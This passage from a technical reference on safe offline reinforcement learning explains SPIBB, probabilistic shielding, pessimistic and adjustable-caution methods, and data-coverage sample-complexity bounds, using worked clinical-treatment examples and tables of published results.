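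SPIBB needs the baseline's exact probabilities, which a clinic seldom has. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes showed in 2020 that SPIBB can use the treatment frequencies in the log instead. If two of three patients in a state received treatment A and one received B, the estimated baseline gives A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) assigns equal probabilities to all actions in a state with no records. For a patient in such a state, the fallback would be a dose chosen at random from the 25 sepsis treatments.

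Wienhöft and colleagues tighten the bound by removing the term $2^{|S|}$. They split a treatment that has many possible results into a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first step is whether the patient moves to condition 1, the next is whether, if not, the patient moves to condition 2, and so on. The chain has the same probabilities as the original treatment, but each step has only two possible results, so $2|S||A|2^{|S|}$ in the logarithm becomes $8|S|^2|A|^2$. The requirement then grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A second version uses the exact distribution of a yes-or-no probability and is tighter still. The chains appear only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same.

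The table applies the formulas to a margin of 0.1, with $\delta = 0.05$, a discount factor of 0.95 and total rewards of at most 1. It ignores any estimated improvement.

| Bound | Pairs that must meet it | 25 states, 4 actions | 1,000 states, 25 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair well sampled | all | 8.2 million | 226 million |
| SPIBB, 2019 | those the policy changes | 32.8 million | 905 million |
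| Two-result steps, 2023 | those the policy changes | 18.3 million | 32 million |
| Exact distribution, 2023 | those the policy changes | 13.3 million | 27 million |

The savings are substantial for large problems. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a tenfold reduction for a problem with about a hundred states, although their formulas give a factor of about five or six. They also say that requiring more than ten million records per pair is infeasible in practice.

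In their experiments, they therefore chose a small threshold for SPIBB, calculated its margin, and found the lower thresholds that the new bounds allow for the same margin. On the 25-cell grid, the tightest bound let the policy start to improve with about half as much data. But margins at such small thresholds are far larger than any possible loss, so equal margins do not mean that the policies are equally safe. The reason to trust the lower thresholds is again the simulation results, from 1,000 runs for each log size.

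**Shared structure.** Sometimes the deployer knows that the same probability applies in many states. For example, a robot's motor may fail equally often wherever the robot is. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the records of state-action pairs that share the same probabilities before comparing the number of records with the threshold. If 40 such pairs have five records each, each pair counts as having 200. In two of the five test tasks, this reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. In a clinic, pooling would require assuming that patients in different states respond identically to a treatment, which is much harder to justify than assuming that a motor fails equally often everywhere.

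The paper's method also removes actions that can't be part of the best policy. If the best possible result of one action is worse than the result another action guarantees, the program discards it without using any data. This check needs only the rewards and the possible transitions, and in two tasks it saved a similar amount of data. A more exact check was impractical because one solver needed six hours to examine a single pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

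Pooling made the worst runs worse than SPIBB's, because one misleading estimate affects every pair that shares it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in a rock-paper-scissors task reduced this effect. The paper stresses that all losses stayed within the permitted margin, which was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. But with 200 records and a discount factor of 0.9 or more, no loss could have exceeded the margin, because it is several times the largest possible difference between two policies.

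### When the baseline is unsafe

A policy that is no worse than the baseline can still be dangerous if the baseline is. If the usual treatment causes a fatal reaction in 5% of patients, SPIBB may keep choosing it wherever the alternatives are rare in the data. Galesloot and colleagues raise this objection to SPIBB as a whole, since it assumes that the baseline is safe but does nothing to ensure it.

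Their answer is a *shield*, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the program looks for improvements. The deployer lists the unsafe states, the target states that count as safe completion, and which transitions are possible. The program takes the rest from the log:

1. It puts an interval around the estimated probability of every possible transition. With $m$ possible transitions, $n$ records of the pair and an overall failure probability $\delta_I$, the interval extends $\sqrt{\log(2m/\delta_I)/(2n)}$ on each side.
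2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability, within these intervals, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes that the safest actions follow.
3. It permits the action only if that probability is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the permitted risk.
4. It removes forbidden actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones.
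5. It runs SPIBB with the new baseline and the permitted actions.

If a threshold is feasible, meaning that at least one action passes in every state, then with probability at least $1-\delta_I$ all permitted actions meet the risk limit in the real process. The shield doesn't permit an action just because a small log shows no harm from it. The driving planner made that mistake by using only its best estimates. Suppose there are 400 possible transitions, $\delta_I = 0.1$, and an action that could lead directly to an unsafe state but never did in the log. With 100 records, the interval still allows a risk of about 21%, so a limit of 20% would exclude the action. With about 113 records, the action could pass.

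Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 runs each. All baselines contained a large random component, and the program estimated them from the log.

| Task | States | SPIBB threshold | Permitted risk | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes with traps | 50 | 3 | 20% | Better than without it, but average slightly below zero on the smallest logs |
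| Wet Chicken, a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 7 | 20% | Better on small logs, similar on large ones |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 64 | 3 | 20% | Almost no policies with negative scores |
| Simplified Pacman with two ghosts | 118,000 | 3 | 1% | Worst 1% better than the unshielded average at every log size |

In these tasks, a negative score means the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. On small Frozen Lake logs, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The shield also improved the worst cases of another method, which penalizes uncertain values instead of counting records.

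Part of this advantage comes from information the unshielded methods lacked, such as which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. The baselines also left plenty of room for improvement because they chose at random half the time in three tasks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. Removing dangerous actions from such a policy is easier than improving on the decisions of careful clinicians.

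The formal guarantee probably did not apply to many of the small logs in which the shield helped most. With three records, the interval in the example above covers every probability from 0 to 1. If no action passes, the program permits the one closest to the limit and any others that are nearly as safe. This rule is sensible, but it no longer keeps the risk below $\theta$.

Even when every action passes, the limit covers the risk from each action onward but not the risk already taken. Suppose each of ten treatments carries an immediate 10% risk of a fatal reaction, and a safe treatment is available at every later step. Each risky treatment passes at $\theta = 0.2$, because the program calculates its risk as if only safe treatments will follow. A policy that chose all ten risky treatments would kill about 65% of patients. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable,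 so a clinic would have to check the risk of the complete policy separately.

The shield also changes the baseline policy. If clinicians give treatment A to 80% of patients, B to 15% and C to 5%, and the shield forbids A, the new baseline gives B to 55% and C to 45%. SPIBB is then designed to do no worse than this new baseline, which may produce a lower average reward than the clinicians' policy.

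The same $\theta$ also becomes less strict as the log grows, because more records narrow the intervals and more actions pass. In some tasks, the shielded baseline performed worse with larger logs. Galesloot and colleagues chose values that worked well on small logs and kept them for the larger ones. A clinic that adds patients to its log every month would need to review $\theta$ as the data accumulate.

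## Adjustable pessimism and settings changed after training

*Pessimism* replaces SPIBB's fixed count threshold with a penalty that shrinks gradually as records accumulate. The program subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty term $u$ from every estimated value and then chooses the action with the highest result:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \beta\,u(s,a).$$

If the log has few distinct states and treatments, $u$ can be one divided by the square root of the number of records. When β is large enough that the true value lies above $Q_{\text{low}}$ with a stated probability, $Q_{\text{low}}$ is a *lower confidence bound*.

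Suppose the usual treatment has an estimated recovery rate of 80% from 400 records, and a new one has 88% from 25 records. Their uncertainty terms are 0.05 and 0.20.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| β | Usual treatment | New treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | new |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.83 | new |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | usual |

The choice reverses at a β of about 0.53. If the new treatment had the same estimate from 100 records, the choice would reverse at 1.6, and with 400 records the new treatment would be chosen at every β.

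Unlike ESRL and SPIBB, this rule has no fallback. If two treatments have two records each, the program picks the one with the higher estimate whatever the value of β, even though the evidence is weak. If a worse treatment has more records than the usual one in some state, raising β favours the worse treatment.

A neural network may see each exact state only once, so it can't rely on simple counts. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) penalises unfamiliar actions indirectly, by adding a training term that lowers the network's values for the actions it currently rates highest and raises its values for the logged actions. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses CQL because its log covers only a small fraction of the possible states. A coefficient α sets the strength of the added term. Because α is not a probability, a deployer can't use it to predict how often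 the policy will make a mistake.

### A low value or a low advantage

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. *Absolute* pessimism uses a low estimate of a policy's value, while *relative* pessimism uses a low estimate of the policy's advantage over the behaviour policy.

Suppose a small log is consistent with two models of the clinic, and the program has to choose between the behaviour policy and two alternatives.

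*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Policy | Recovery rate in model 1 | Recovery rate in model 2 | Lowest value | Lowest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | −30 points |
| B | 55% | 95% | 55% | +5 points |

Absolute pessimism leads to choosing A, which lowers the clinic's recovery rate by 30 percentage points if model 2 is true, while relative pessimism leads to choosing B, which improves on the clinicians in both models. The log is consistent with a wide range of overall recovery rates, but this uncertainty affects B and the behaviour policy alike, so it cancels when the two are compared.

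### A guarantee for every β

Cheng and colleagues' method, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), trains two components against each other. The *actor* is the policy $\pi$. The *critic* is a function $f(s,a)$ that scores actions. With $\mu$ for the behaviour policy, the method uses two averages over the logged data:

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big], \qquad E(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)^2\big].$$

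$L$ is the average amount by which the critic scores the actor's action above the logged one. $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the expected reward plus the discounted score of the actor's next action, so $E$ measures how inconsistent the critic's scores are with the process that produced the data.

For each policy, the critic $f^\pi$ is the function that minimises $L + \beta E$. It makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the clinicians, subject to a penalty for inconsistency. The actor is the policy with the highest $L(\pi,f^\pi)$. A larger β constrains the critic more, so it means less pessimism in ATAC, whereas it means more in the value penalty above.

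Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The argument has six steps:

1. By a standard result, the true advantage of a policy satisfies $(1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\mu)) = L(\pi,Q^\pi)$, where $Q^\pi$ contains the true action values.
2. True values are consistent, so $E(\pi,Q^\pi)=0$, and adding $\beta E(\pi,Q^\pi)$ to the right-hand side changes nothing.
3. The critic $f^\pi$ has the lowest $L+\beta E$ of all available functions. If $Q^\pi$ is one of them, then $L(\pi,Q^\pi)+\beta E(\pi,Q^\pi)$ is at least $L(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta E(\pi,f^\pi)$.
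4. Neither β nor $E$ is negative, so $L(\pi,f^\pi)$ alone is no larger than that sum. It is therefore a lower bound on the true advantage, scaled by $1-\gamma$.
5. If the actor is the behaviour policy itself, its actions have the same distribution as the logged ones. $L(\mu,f)$ is then zero for every $f$, so the bound is exactly zero.
6. The actor has the highest bound of all available policies. If the behaviour policy is one of them, the highest bound is at least zero, so the chosen policy is no worse than the behaviour policy.

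β can take any non-negative value, and the benchmark at every setting is the behaviour policy. The argument still holds when treatments are missing from the log, because it compares the learned policy with the clinicians and doesn't require an accurate estimate of a missing treatment's value.

### What the argument takes for granted

Step 3 requires the critic's function class to contain the true values. If the class contained only functions that score the patient's state and ignore the treatment, $L$ would be zero for every policy, and the program could choose a harmful policy without lowering its bound. Richer classes make this failure less likely but need more data.

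Step 6 requires the policy class to contain the behaviour policy. This may fail in a clinic, where doctors respond to things the chart doesn't record. A policy that uses only the chart can't reproduce their decisions exactly.

The six steps also use exact averages, as if the log were infinite. For $N$ logged records, Cheng and colleagues bound the loss against the behaviour policy by a quantity of order

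$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N},$$

plus an optimisation error. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $d$ measures the complexity of the function and policy classes. Suppose there are a million records, $d$ is 100, $V_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Ignoring the hidden constants and the optimisation error, the bound is 0.22 at β = 10, 0.40 at β = 100 and 2.2 at β = 1,000. The last figure is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. With a finite log, "every β" therefore means every β that is small compared with $N$.

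A clinic that wants a large improvement may need a β outside the safe range. Cheng and colleagues prove a separate result about competing with the best policy that the log covers well, but it requires β to grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. In the example, β would be about 460, and the bound on the loss relative to the clinicians would be about 1.1. The hidden constants could change these figures, and more data would lower the bound.

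In the theory, the deployed policy is a random mixture of all the policies that training produced, and the optimiser must keep its average shortfall close to zero. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient method for this only for linear functions with one family of policies. Their software trains neural networks with a standard optimiser that has no such guarantee.

Even if every premise holds, the clinic may gain nothing. Suppose all logged patients received treatment 1, which cures 30%, while treatment 2 would cure 90%. If the critic can give treatment 2 a very low score, the program keeps treatment 1 at every β. The policy then meets the guarantee, but its cure rate is 60 percentage points lower than treatment 2's would be.

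### How much the setting matters in practice

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC with values of β from 0 to 256 on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. On one log from a hopping robot, relative pessimism beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10. A version with absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range of β.

The next table shows median scores over ten training runs, with the best β for each method and log. Cheng and colleagues found these values by running the policies in the simulator.

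| Log | Behaviour policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, mixed mediocre and expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Walking robot, mediocre data | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Robot hand moving an object, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the human demonstrations, no value of β gave performance close to the behaviour policy's. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class did not contain the demonstrators' behaviour, because people may respond to more than the recorded state. None of the other offline methods they compared matched the demonstrators either. Clinical logs also record human decisions, so these failures may be more relevant to a hospital than the successes on logs from trained controllers.

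Cheng and colleagues also pooled the policies from all settings, training runs and later stages of training. In 11 of the 16 datasets without human or cloned demonstrations, more than half of these policies beat the behaviour policy. But for the hopping robot's replay log, at least 30% of them scored about 90% or more below the behaviour policy, and on expert data for a hammering task, the median policy scored 60% below it. The pool includes policies that had not finished training. The theorem doesn't cover these, but a deployer who stops training too early could end up with one.

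*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the strength of the improvement step. It starts from TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value minus a penalty for squared distance from the logged action. A setting $T$ controls the weight on value, so a higher $T$ is less cautious. The paper's alternative trains a chain of policies, each with an equal share of $T$. The penalty keeps the first policy near the logged actions and each later one near its predecessor.

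They ran both methods on nine D4RL tasks, with four training runs per setting. The table gives mean scores.

| Policies in the chain | T up to 1.5 | T above 1.5, up to 10 | T above 10, up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

A deployer who set $T$ too high with TD3+BC would lose most of the performance. When $T$ was above 1.5, TD3+BC had a mean score below 20 in 54% of combinations of task and setting, compared with 25% for chains of four.

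The comparison is biased towards the chains, however, because Choi and colleagues set the boundaries between the ranges after seeing the results. The middle range begins where TD3+BC peaks and ends just before the chain of four falls below 90% of its own peak. The same $T$ also means different things for the two methods. In the middle range, the first policy in a chain of four has a step of at most 2.5 and already averages about 71. Most of the gain over TD3+BC at the same $T$ could therefore come from the smaller first step, which also makes the critic's training targets more conservative. In a control experiment, moving the anchor to the preceding policy helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and lowered the average by 0.73 points.

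Choi and colleagues prove that a chain improves the policy, up to stated errors, if the critic stays fixed. But their trained critics change along with the first policy, so a deployer can't use the bound to determine which $T$ is safe.

### Leaving the setting to the user

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the field's focus on conservatism to its usual goal of producing a fixed policy that is deployed directly and does not learn from new experience. The developer then has to choose the degree of caution before anyone has seen the policy perform. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the operator adjust it after training.

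Their method, LION, gives the policy a number λ between 0 and 1 as an additional input. It first trains one network to imitate the logged behaviour and several others to predict the next state and reward. The policy then practises on simulated episodes, where at each step it maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{lowest predicted reward}) - (1-\lambda)\times(\text{squared distance from the imitated action}).$$

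At λ = 0 the policy imitates the logged actions, and at λ = 1 it maximizes only predicted reward. The program draws a new λ for each simulated episode, so one network learns the whole range. About three quarters of the draws fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1, because the extremes are harder to learn. At λ = 0, an extra term penalizes differences between the policy's actions and the logged ones. Without it, the policy could match the imitation network in simulated states and still depart from the real data.

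The simpler approach is to train a separate policy for each setting. When Swazinna and colleagues tried this with another method, MOPO, neighbouring settings often produced very different behaviour. Training one network for all settings made its behaviour change more smoothly between them.

In tests on 16 logs from a simulated industrial plant, LION's performance usually rose with λ to a single peak and then fell, while the distance from the original policy increased steadily. On 13 of the 16 logs, LION matched or beat the best competing method at some λ. That λ varied widely, so a value that works on one plant is little help in choosing one for another.

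Swazinna and colleagues suggest that an operator start with λ at 0, raise it by 0.05 at a time, and go back one step as soon as performance drops. On the three logs they report, the procedure ended at settings of 0.2, 0.35 and 1.0, with better results than the same procedure with MOPO. The support for this advice is experimental, and the advice depends on the policy imitating the log well at λ = 0. Results on human demonstrations suggest that imitation can fail. Plain imitation scored only 34.4 on the pen task, against 207.8 for the demonstrators, so the most cautious setting would already have performed far worse than they did.

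The procedure also needs many trials at each setting. Suppose a clinic with an 80% recovery rate treats 100 patients at each λ, and the first increase in λ raises the true recovery rate by one percentage point. The observed rate would still fall in about 43% of cases, which would lead the clinic to stop raising λ. To reduce that chance to 5%, the clinic would need about 8,700 patients per setting. A plant that runs thousands of short cycles can collect this much data far more easily than a hospital.

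A later paper, *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023), automates the search for λ and compares seven strategies on 19 logs. Stopping at the first drop in performance kept losses against the original policy close to zero but gave the lowest final returns. A more tolerant rule stops only when performance falls below the original policy's, then returns to the best λ seen so far. It kept losses almost as low and came close to the best final returns, but its results fell sharply when only a few live trials were allowed. A search that picks all its trial settings in advance did better with few trials, but it performed worse than the original policy more often during the search.

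### Does any guarantee cover a setting chosen later?

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a dial with a statistical meaning. Their network takes a number $\delta$ as an additional input and estimates $Q(s,a,\delta)$, the highest value that the best achievable $Q^*(s,a)$ reaches with confidence $1-\delta$. During training, the program draws $\delta$ at random between 0 and 1. In the version for small problems, it subtracts a penalty of

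$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records. With α = 0.5, the new treatment in the first table of this section would win at $\delta = 0.5$ and lose at $\delta = 0.05$, with the switch at about 0.32.

While the policy is in use, the program compares its predictions at different levels of pessimism with the rewards and states it observes, and shifts towards the levels that fit best. In a test on a small grid with dangerous cells, movement was more reliable than in the training data. The adaptive policy became less cautious over ten episodes, while CQL stayed too cautious when its coefficient was 0.2 or more.

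On 17 Atari games, adapting the level of pessimism clearly improved scores on only one of three datasets. On that dataset, which contained the earliest 10% of another program's experience, the adaptive method scored 77.8, compared with 64.7 for a fixed level of pessimism and 65.8 for CQL. A method without explicit pessimism scored 73.8, so much of the gain may come from less caution. On the other two datasets, the adaptive method led CQL by 2 to 4 points, well within the uncertainty of its own scores.

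For problems small enough to list every state and action, Hong and colleagues prove that the estimates at any fixed $\delta$ lie below $Q^*$ everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided α is large enough. At $\delta = 0.9$, the guaranteed probability is only 10%. They leave open whether the result holds for the neural networks they used on Atari. The theorem also doesn't cover a $\delta$ that the program picks after seeing patients' outcomes.

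Capping $\delta$ in advance would close part of this gap. Hong and colleagues also show that the estimates never fall as $\delta$ rises, so if the estimates at $\delta = 0.1$ lie below $Q^*$, those at every smaller $\delta$ do too. A clinic that limited $\delta$ to 0.1 or less before deployment would therefore keep the 90% guarantee whichever level it chose later, and for whatever reason.

But the guarantee covers $Q^*$, which assumes the best possible care after the first treatment. Suppose that care would cure 90% of patients and the estimate is 60%. The estimate is a correct lower bound even if the deployed policy makes poor choices after the first treatment and cures only 40%. In that case, the clinic has overestimated what its own policy will achieve.

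## How the quality of the log limits what can be learned

How much a program can learn depends on the quality of the log, meaning both how good the logged decisions were and how widely they varied. A deployer can change α, β or λ at any time, but changing them does not add records of a treatment that clinicians never gave.

Suppose the best available treatment cures 90% of patients. At one hospital, every clinician gives the second-best treatment, which cures 85%. At another, half the clinicians give the best treatment and half give one that cures only 30%, so the hospital cures 60% of its patients overall. The first hospital makes better decisions, since its cure rate falls 5 percentage points short of the best treatment's, compared with 30 at the second. But the first hospital's log contains no evidence about the best treatment, while the second's contains everything a program needs to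 raise the cure rate there from 60% to 90%.

### Coverage of a single policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by comparing the log with one target policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of the target policy's decisions in which it would meet state $s$ and give treatment $a$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the same pair under the process that produced the log. The *single-policy concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

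$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The ratio for the best policy is usually written $C^\star$. It is 1 if the log came from the best policy itself, and infinite if clinicians never give a treatment that the best policy needs. In the example above, it is infinite at the first hospital and 2 at the second. Many earlier theorems held only if this ratio was bounded for every possible policy, so the log had to cover even treatments that no sensible clinician would give.

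Suppose there are 25 treatments and the expert is a fixed standard of care. Clinicians follow it in 90% of cases and choose among all 25 treatments at random in the other 10%. The standard treatment then makes up 90.4% of the records in a state, and each alternative 0.4%. The ratio is 1/0.904, or about 1.1, where the standard treatment is best, and 1/0.004, or 250, where an alternative is best. The same amount of variation can therefore give excellent or very poor coverage, depending on whether the standard treatment is the best one.

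In a sequence of decisions, the ratios can multiply. The next table shows the worst case, in which patients reach the relevant state at each step only if they received the best treatment at every earlier step.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| How clinicians chose | $C^\star$ for one decision | $C^\star$ for ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard with 10% random choices, standard always best | 1.1 | 2.7 |
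| The same, but standard wrong at one step | 250 | 620 |
| The same, but standard wrong at two steps | – | 140,000 |
| Entirely at random | 25 | 95 trillion |

For a single decision, a log of random choices is ten times better than the log of a mistaken expert. Over ten decisions it can be far worse, because almost no patient receives the right sequence by chance. The problem may be less severe with real patients. If a patient's later condition hardly depends on earlier treatment, the log still contains the relevant states, and the ratio stays near 250 with two mistakes.

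### How the threshold and the log combine

To see what a strict gate adds to this problem, take one state and one alternative treatment. Suppose the clinic knows the value of the expert's action exactly, the alternative is better by 0.1, and single outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5. After $n$ trials, the standard error of the estimate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If the prior has little influence, an estimated gain of 0.1 just reaches the threshold when

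$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_\alpha}{0.1}\right)^2 = 25\,z_\alpha^2,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires. This gives about 41 trials at α = 0.10, 68 at 0.05 and 136 at 0.01. If the alternative appears in 0.4% of visits to the state, α = 0.05 takes about 17,000 visits and α = 0.01 about 34,000. The sepsis log has an average of about 130 visits per state, which would yield roughly half a record of such a treatment.

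The required number of visits is $25\,z_\alpha^2$ divided by the treatment's share of the log, so the effects of a stricter threshold and a rarer treatment multiply. Tightening α from 0.10 to 0.01 roughly triples the requirement, and reducing the random share of the log from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten.

With these numbers of visits, an estimate equal to the true gain would just reach the threshold. But the estimate falls below the true gain about half the time, so the gate would open in only about half of such logs. For the gate to open in 80% of logs, the clinic needs about 39,000 visits at α = 0.05 and 63,000 at α = 0.01.

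The table below fixes the log at 20,000 visits and shows how often the gate would open for the better treatment.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Random share of the log | Expected records of the better treatment | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 80 | 69% | 56% | 30% |
| 50% | 400 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

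A clinic loses little by setting a strict threshold when half the choices in the log are random, but when only 1% are, the gate usually stays shut even at the loosest of the three thresholds. The table is also optimistic because it assumes the program tests the right alternative. With 24 alternatives, a worse one that did well by luck may become the candidate instead. To produce the log in the last row, a clinic would have to give 48% of its patients something other than the standard treatment.

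### What anyone can guarantee for a single decision

The calculation so far covers one treatment with a known gain. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove what a pessimistic program can guarantee without knowing any of the values. For one state, $A$ treatments and rewards between 0 and 1, their program chooses a treatment $\hat a$ whose average reward $r(\hat a)$ satisfies

$$r(a^\star) - r(\hat a) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(2A/\delta)}{N}}$$

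with probability at least $1-2\delta$, if the number of records $N$ is at least $8C^\star\log(1/\delta)$. Here $a^\star$ is the best treatment. With 25 treatments and δ = 0.05, keeping the loss to 0.1 takes about 3,100 records if the standard treatment is best and 690,000 if an alternative is. The second figure far exceeds the 17,000 visits above because the theorem has to allow for errors in all 25 estimates and for every possible distribution of rewards.

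A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on coverage. For $C^\star$ of 2 or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that every method has a worst-case expected loss at least on the order of $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, unless that exceeds the largest possible loss.

When $C^\star$ is below 2, the best treatment makes up more than half of the log, and the much simpler rule of giving the most common treatment does better. ESRL also uses this rule as its fallback. The rule's expected loss falls exponentially with the number of records. If the best treatment has a 90.4% share, the bound on that loss is already about 0.005 with ten records. The rule has no such guarantee once $C^\star$ exceeds 2, because the most common treatment may then be the wrong one.

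This makes it hard to set the level of caution before knowing how good the log is. With a large enough weight on the uncertainty penalty, the pessimistic program chooses the most common treatment, and with a small enough weight it chooses the one with the highest estimate. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single rule for setting the weight is optimal across the whole range of $C^\star$. A weight large enough to achieve the exponential rate at $C^\star = 1.5$ is too cautious for some problems with $C^\star = 6$.

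Surprisingly, this conflict disappears when patients can be in two or more states. One rule for the penalty then achieves the best possible order of loss at every $C^\star$, apart from logarithms. With $S$ states and a single decision per patient, that order is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

The second term remains even if every logged decision was the best one. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 records, and 999 of its 1,000 patient states each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given patient. Each of these rare states has a 37% chance of never appearing in the log, so nearly 4% of future patients will arrive in a state missing from the log.

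The next table gives solutions to the formula for a loss of 0.1 with 1,000 states, leaving out logarithms and setting the unknown constants to 1. The absolute numbers are therefore only rough, but comparing the rows shows how strongly coverage matters.

| $C^\star$ | Records for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 119,000 |
| 25 | 2.4 million |
| 250 | 25 million |

With several states, the most common treatment is no longer a safe choice even when $C^\star$ is close to 1. The best treatment can appear in about 91% of a log's records while the wrong one has a slight majority in a state that accounts for nearly 10% of patients. A program that copies the majority will give those patients the wrong treatment however long the log becomes. ESRL could correct this mistake, because the state would eventually have enough records of both treatments for the test to allow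 a switch. But while the log is small, the test prevents that switch, and a stricter α prevents it for longer.

### Sequences of decisions

For sequences, Rashidinejad and colleagues left a gap between what their program achieves and what they could prove impossible. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed most of it. They consider patients who each receive $H$ decisions, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward, their pessimistic program needs a number of patients of order

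$$\frac{H^3 S\,C^\star}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. They also construct problems in which no method can succeed with fewer, up to logarithms and constants. Twice as many steps therefore mean eight times as many patients for the same $\varepsilon$. The number of treatments does not appear in the formula because $C^\star$ already reflects how thinly the log spreads across them. In the ten-decision example, a standard that is wrong at one step raises $C^\star$ from 2.7 to 620, so the clinic would need more than 200 times as many patients.

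However, a clinic can't use the formula to set a recruitment target, because the theorems establish how the requirement grows but leave its actual size very uncertain. Li and colleagues give a constant of 204,800 for the upper bound and about one in 69 billion for the lower bound, and they describe both as conservative.

They also refine $C^\star$ so that mistakes in common states raise it less. Their *clipped* coefficient caps $d^\star(s,a)$, the best policy's share, at $1/S$. For example, a single decision might have 1,000 states, with the standard wrong only in one that accounts for 10% of patients. The best treatment for that state then makes up 0.04% of all records. The ordinary ratio is 0.1/0.0004, or 250, while the clipped one is 0.001/0.0004, or 2.5. The lower value makes sense because a state this common accumulates records of its rare treatments about a hundred times as fast as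 a typical state does. Both of Li and colleagues' bounds hold with the clipped coefficient.

In general, a clinic can't compute $C^\star$ before it starts, as Li and colleagues show with a small example. A log contains $K$ patients, and at the first decision clinicians choose an unusual treatment with probability $1/K$. For large $K$, about 37% of such logs contain no patient who received it. $C^\star$ is $K$ if that treatment is better than the usual one, and barely above 1 if it is worse. With 10,000 patients, the coefficient could therefore be 10,000 or 1.0001, and a clinic whose log has no such patient couldn't tell which from the data. The program can run without knowing the coefficient, but the clinic won't know whether it has enough data.

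### Planning the log in advance

A hospital might hope to avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how to collect its data. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how well the best such plan can do if the hospital has to fix it in advance and can't adjust it as results arrive. For $A$ treatments, $S$ states and $H$ steps, they prove that every plan needs, in the worst case, a number of patients of at least the order of

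$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with probability above $1-\delta$.

The proof uses a process like a combination lock, in which one treatment at each step leads towards recovery and all the others lead to a dead end. If clinicians choose at random among 25 treatments, a patient gets the right treatment at all ten steps with a probability of one in 95 trillion, and the log contains no useful evidence until that happens. Choosing at random is still the best plan when the hospital doesn't know the combination, because the combination might consist of treatments that another plan would neglect. If each alternative has a 0.4% chance of being chosen, the $25^{10}$ in Xiao and colleagues' formula becomes $250^{10}$, which is ten billion times as large.

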